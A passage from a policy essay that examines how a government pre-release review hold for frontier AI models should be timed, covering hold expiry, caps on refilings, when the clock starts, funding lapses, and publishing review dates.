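Letting developers release a model when the hold expires gives officials a reason to finish on time and less to threaten developers with. Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint, the requirement would be weakest when the evaluator was most short-staffed. If CAISI were too busy to test a dangerous model, the developer could release it untested. The blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms, but as Khan says, liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

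A continued hold avoids that danger but creates the problem seen at CFIUS, where agencies lose little when they are late. Developers would also depend on CAISI's budget. Khan's compromise of a limited extension is better than either extreme if the extension is short and officials can use it only once.

Under De Mooy's version, officials who had found something serious by the deadline could still stop the release, but they would have to name the law that allowed it and give reasons. This would work only if such a law existed, so Rasser wants Congress to create a narrow emergency power. Under that power, officials could review a specific threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, but they would then have to issue a written decision within 30 days.

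Officials could still ask for more time even if developers were automatically free to release a model when the hold expired. American merger review works this way, and companies still sign timing agreements that delay closing their deals. Officials could ask a developer on day 44 to wait voluntarily, and the developer might feel pressure to agree because the same officials would review its next model.

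### A cap on refilings and a formal extension

None of these proposals caps refilings, so the case for a cap is inferred from merger review. In the example, a limit of one refiling shortens the average wait by only about four days, but no developer waits more than 104 days. A cap would therefore mainly help the models with the longest delays.

One objection to a cap on refilings is that officials could make up the lost time in consultation. Another is that the cap needs a definition of "the same model". A developer under pressure could retrain a held model slightly, rename it and file it as a new model, with the full number of refilings available again. The definition would have to cover close variants of a held model without covering every later product from the same developer.

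A formal extension could replace refiling in most cases. De Mooy suggests limiting a review to five outcomes, each requiring a written explanation: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Another suggestion is a public log of waivers and extensions for cases where the government fails to report on its reviews. The same log could record every extension of a hold.

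Publishing the reasons for an extension carries some risk. A notice that a model needs 15 more days because testers broke its safeguards would interest attackers and embarrass the developer. Officials could publish a general reason at once and the details after release. The more serious objection is that few people will use a formal extension when an informal route is easier. At CFIUS, refilings far outnumber formal extensions. A formal extension would therefore reduce refiling only if a restart were harder to get.

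### Starting and stopping the clock

Most of the delay in consultation depends on who decides that a submission is complete. Under a fairly strict rule, officials would publish a list of required items, and the clock would start when the developer had supplied them, unless officials named a missing item within, say, five business days. If they did not answer, the clock would start anyway. But a developer could submit poor documents and use up the hold while officials asked for better ones.

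Starting the clock at first access to any version would include consultation in the official count. But a developer could then hand over an early version, wait 45 days and release a very different one. A workable rule might combine a short hold on the final version with a longer limit starting at first access. In the example, a total limit of 75 days would cover 14 days of consultation, the 45-day hold and 16 more days for problems. Both limits are inferences from the draft stage at CFIUS, and nobody has tried them on AI models.

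Tolling, or pausing the clock, is fair when a developer is slow to answer, but it also lets officials gain time by asking broad questions, as critics of European merger review have reason to fear. According to Dechert, CFIUS may instead reject companies' notice if they miss a deadline for answering its proposed mitigation terms. That would be harsher for an AI developer, which would have to restart the whole review, so a pause of a few days seems more proportionate.

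Funding lapses are harder to deal with. The 76-day lapse of 2026 was longer than the whole 45-day hold in the example. Pausing the clock would have kept every model under review off the market throughout the lapse, through no fault of the developers. If the clock had kept running, models would have been released untested. OpenAI's blueprint would apparently allow release, since it lists staffing and "other constraints" among the reasons for letting a developer proceed. Congress could avoid this choice by funding reviewers for several years at a time. Rasser cites estimates of $84 million to $100 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI, which is small compared with the cost of idle models.

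### Publishing elapsed time for each model

De Mooy asks for annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Secrecy, on this view, should protect technical findings but not the fact that a review took place. For a measure that consultation and refiling could not distort, the government would also need to publish four dates for each model:

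- when officials first had access to any version
- when the formal hold began
- when the first outside partner received the model
- when the general public could use it

These figures could not be anonymous because there are so few developers. Readers would know which company had waited and might guess that its model had a security problem. But the launch date is public anyway, and officials could delay publishing the figures until the model was on sale. Elapsed time could also mislead, since a long gap after first access might only mean that the developer was still training the model.

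The government has been moving away from disclosure. According to De Mooy, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released its framework as of October 13.

### Whether flexible time makes releases safer

The case for flexible time is that some dangers take longer to address than the law allows. When Anthropic found that its classifiers were too weak, waiting six more weeks was clearly better than releasing the model on schedule. Officials and developers also learn during a review what conditions would make a release acceptable. Similarly, withdrawals gave CFIUS time to identify mitigation measures in 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis. The research on drug approvals suggests that a rigid deadline could lead to a bad decision. Some customers would accept the wait. Tyler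 Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that a short review that improves security is often worth it for businesses.

The argument against extending a hold by consent is that consent can hide who caused the delay and why. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's program as voluntary "in name only" and warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. A developer that has agreed to wait has no formal decision to appeal. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, so it objects mainly to secret and unchecked power, not to every delay.

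Both cases are strong, and they are compatible, because extra time can be useful even when a developer gives it under pressure. The case for safety is most convincing when someone can name the problem and say what the extra time is for. Anthropic did this in November, when it identified weak classifiers and scheduled another look for January. De Mooy describes the government's process that summer as lacking published criteria and defined timelines. This left outsiders with little basis for judging whether the 13-day delay had made GPT-5.6 safer.
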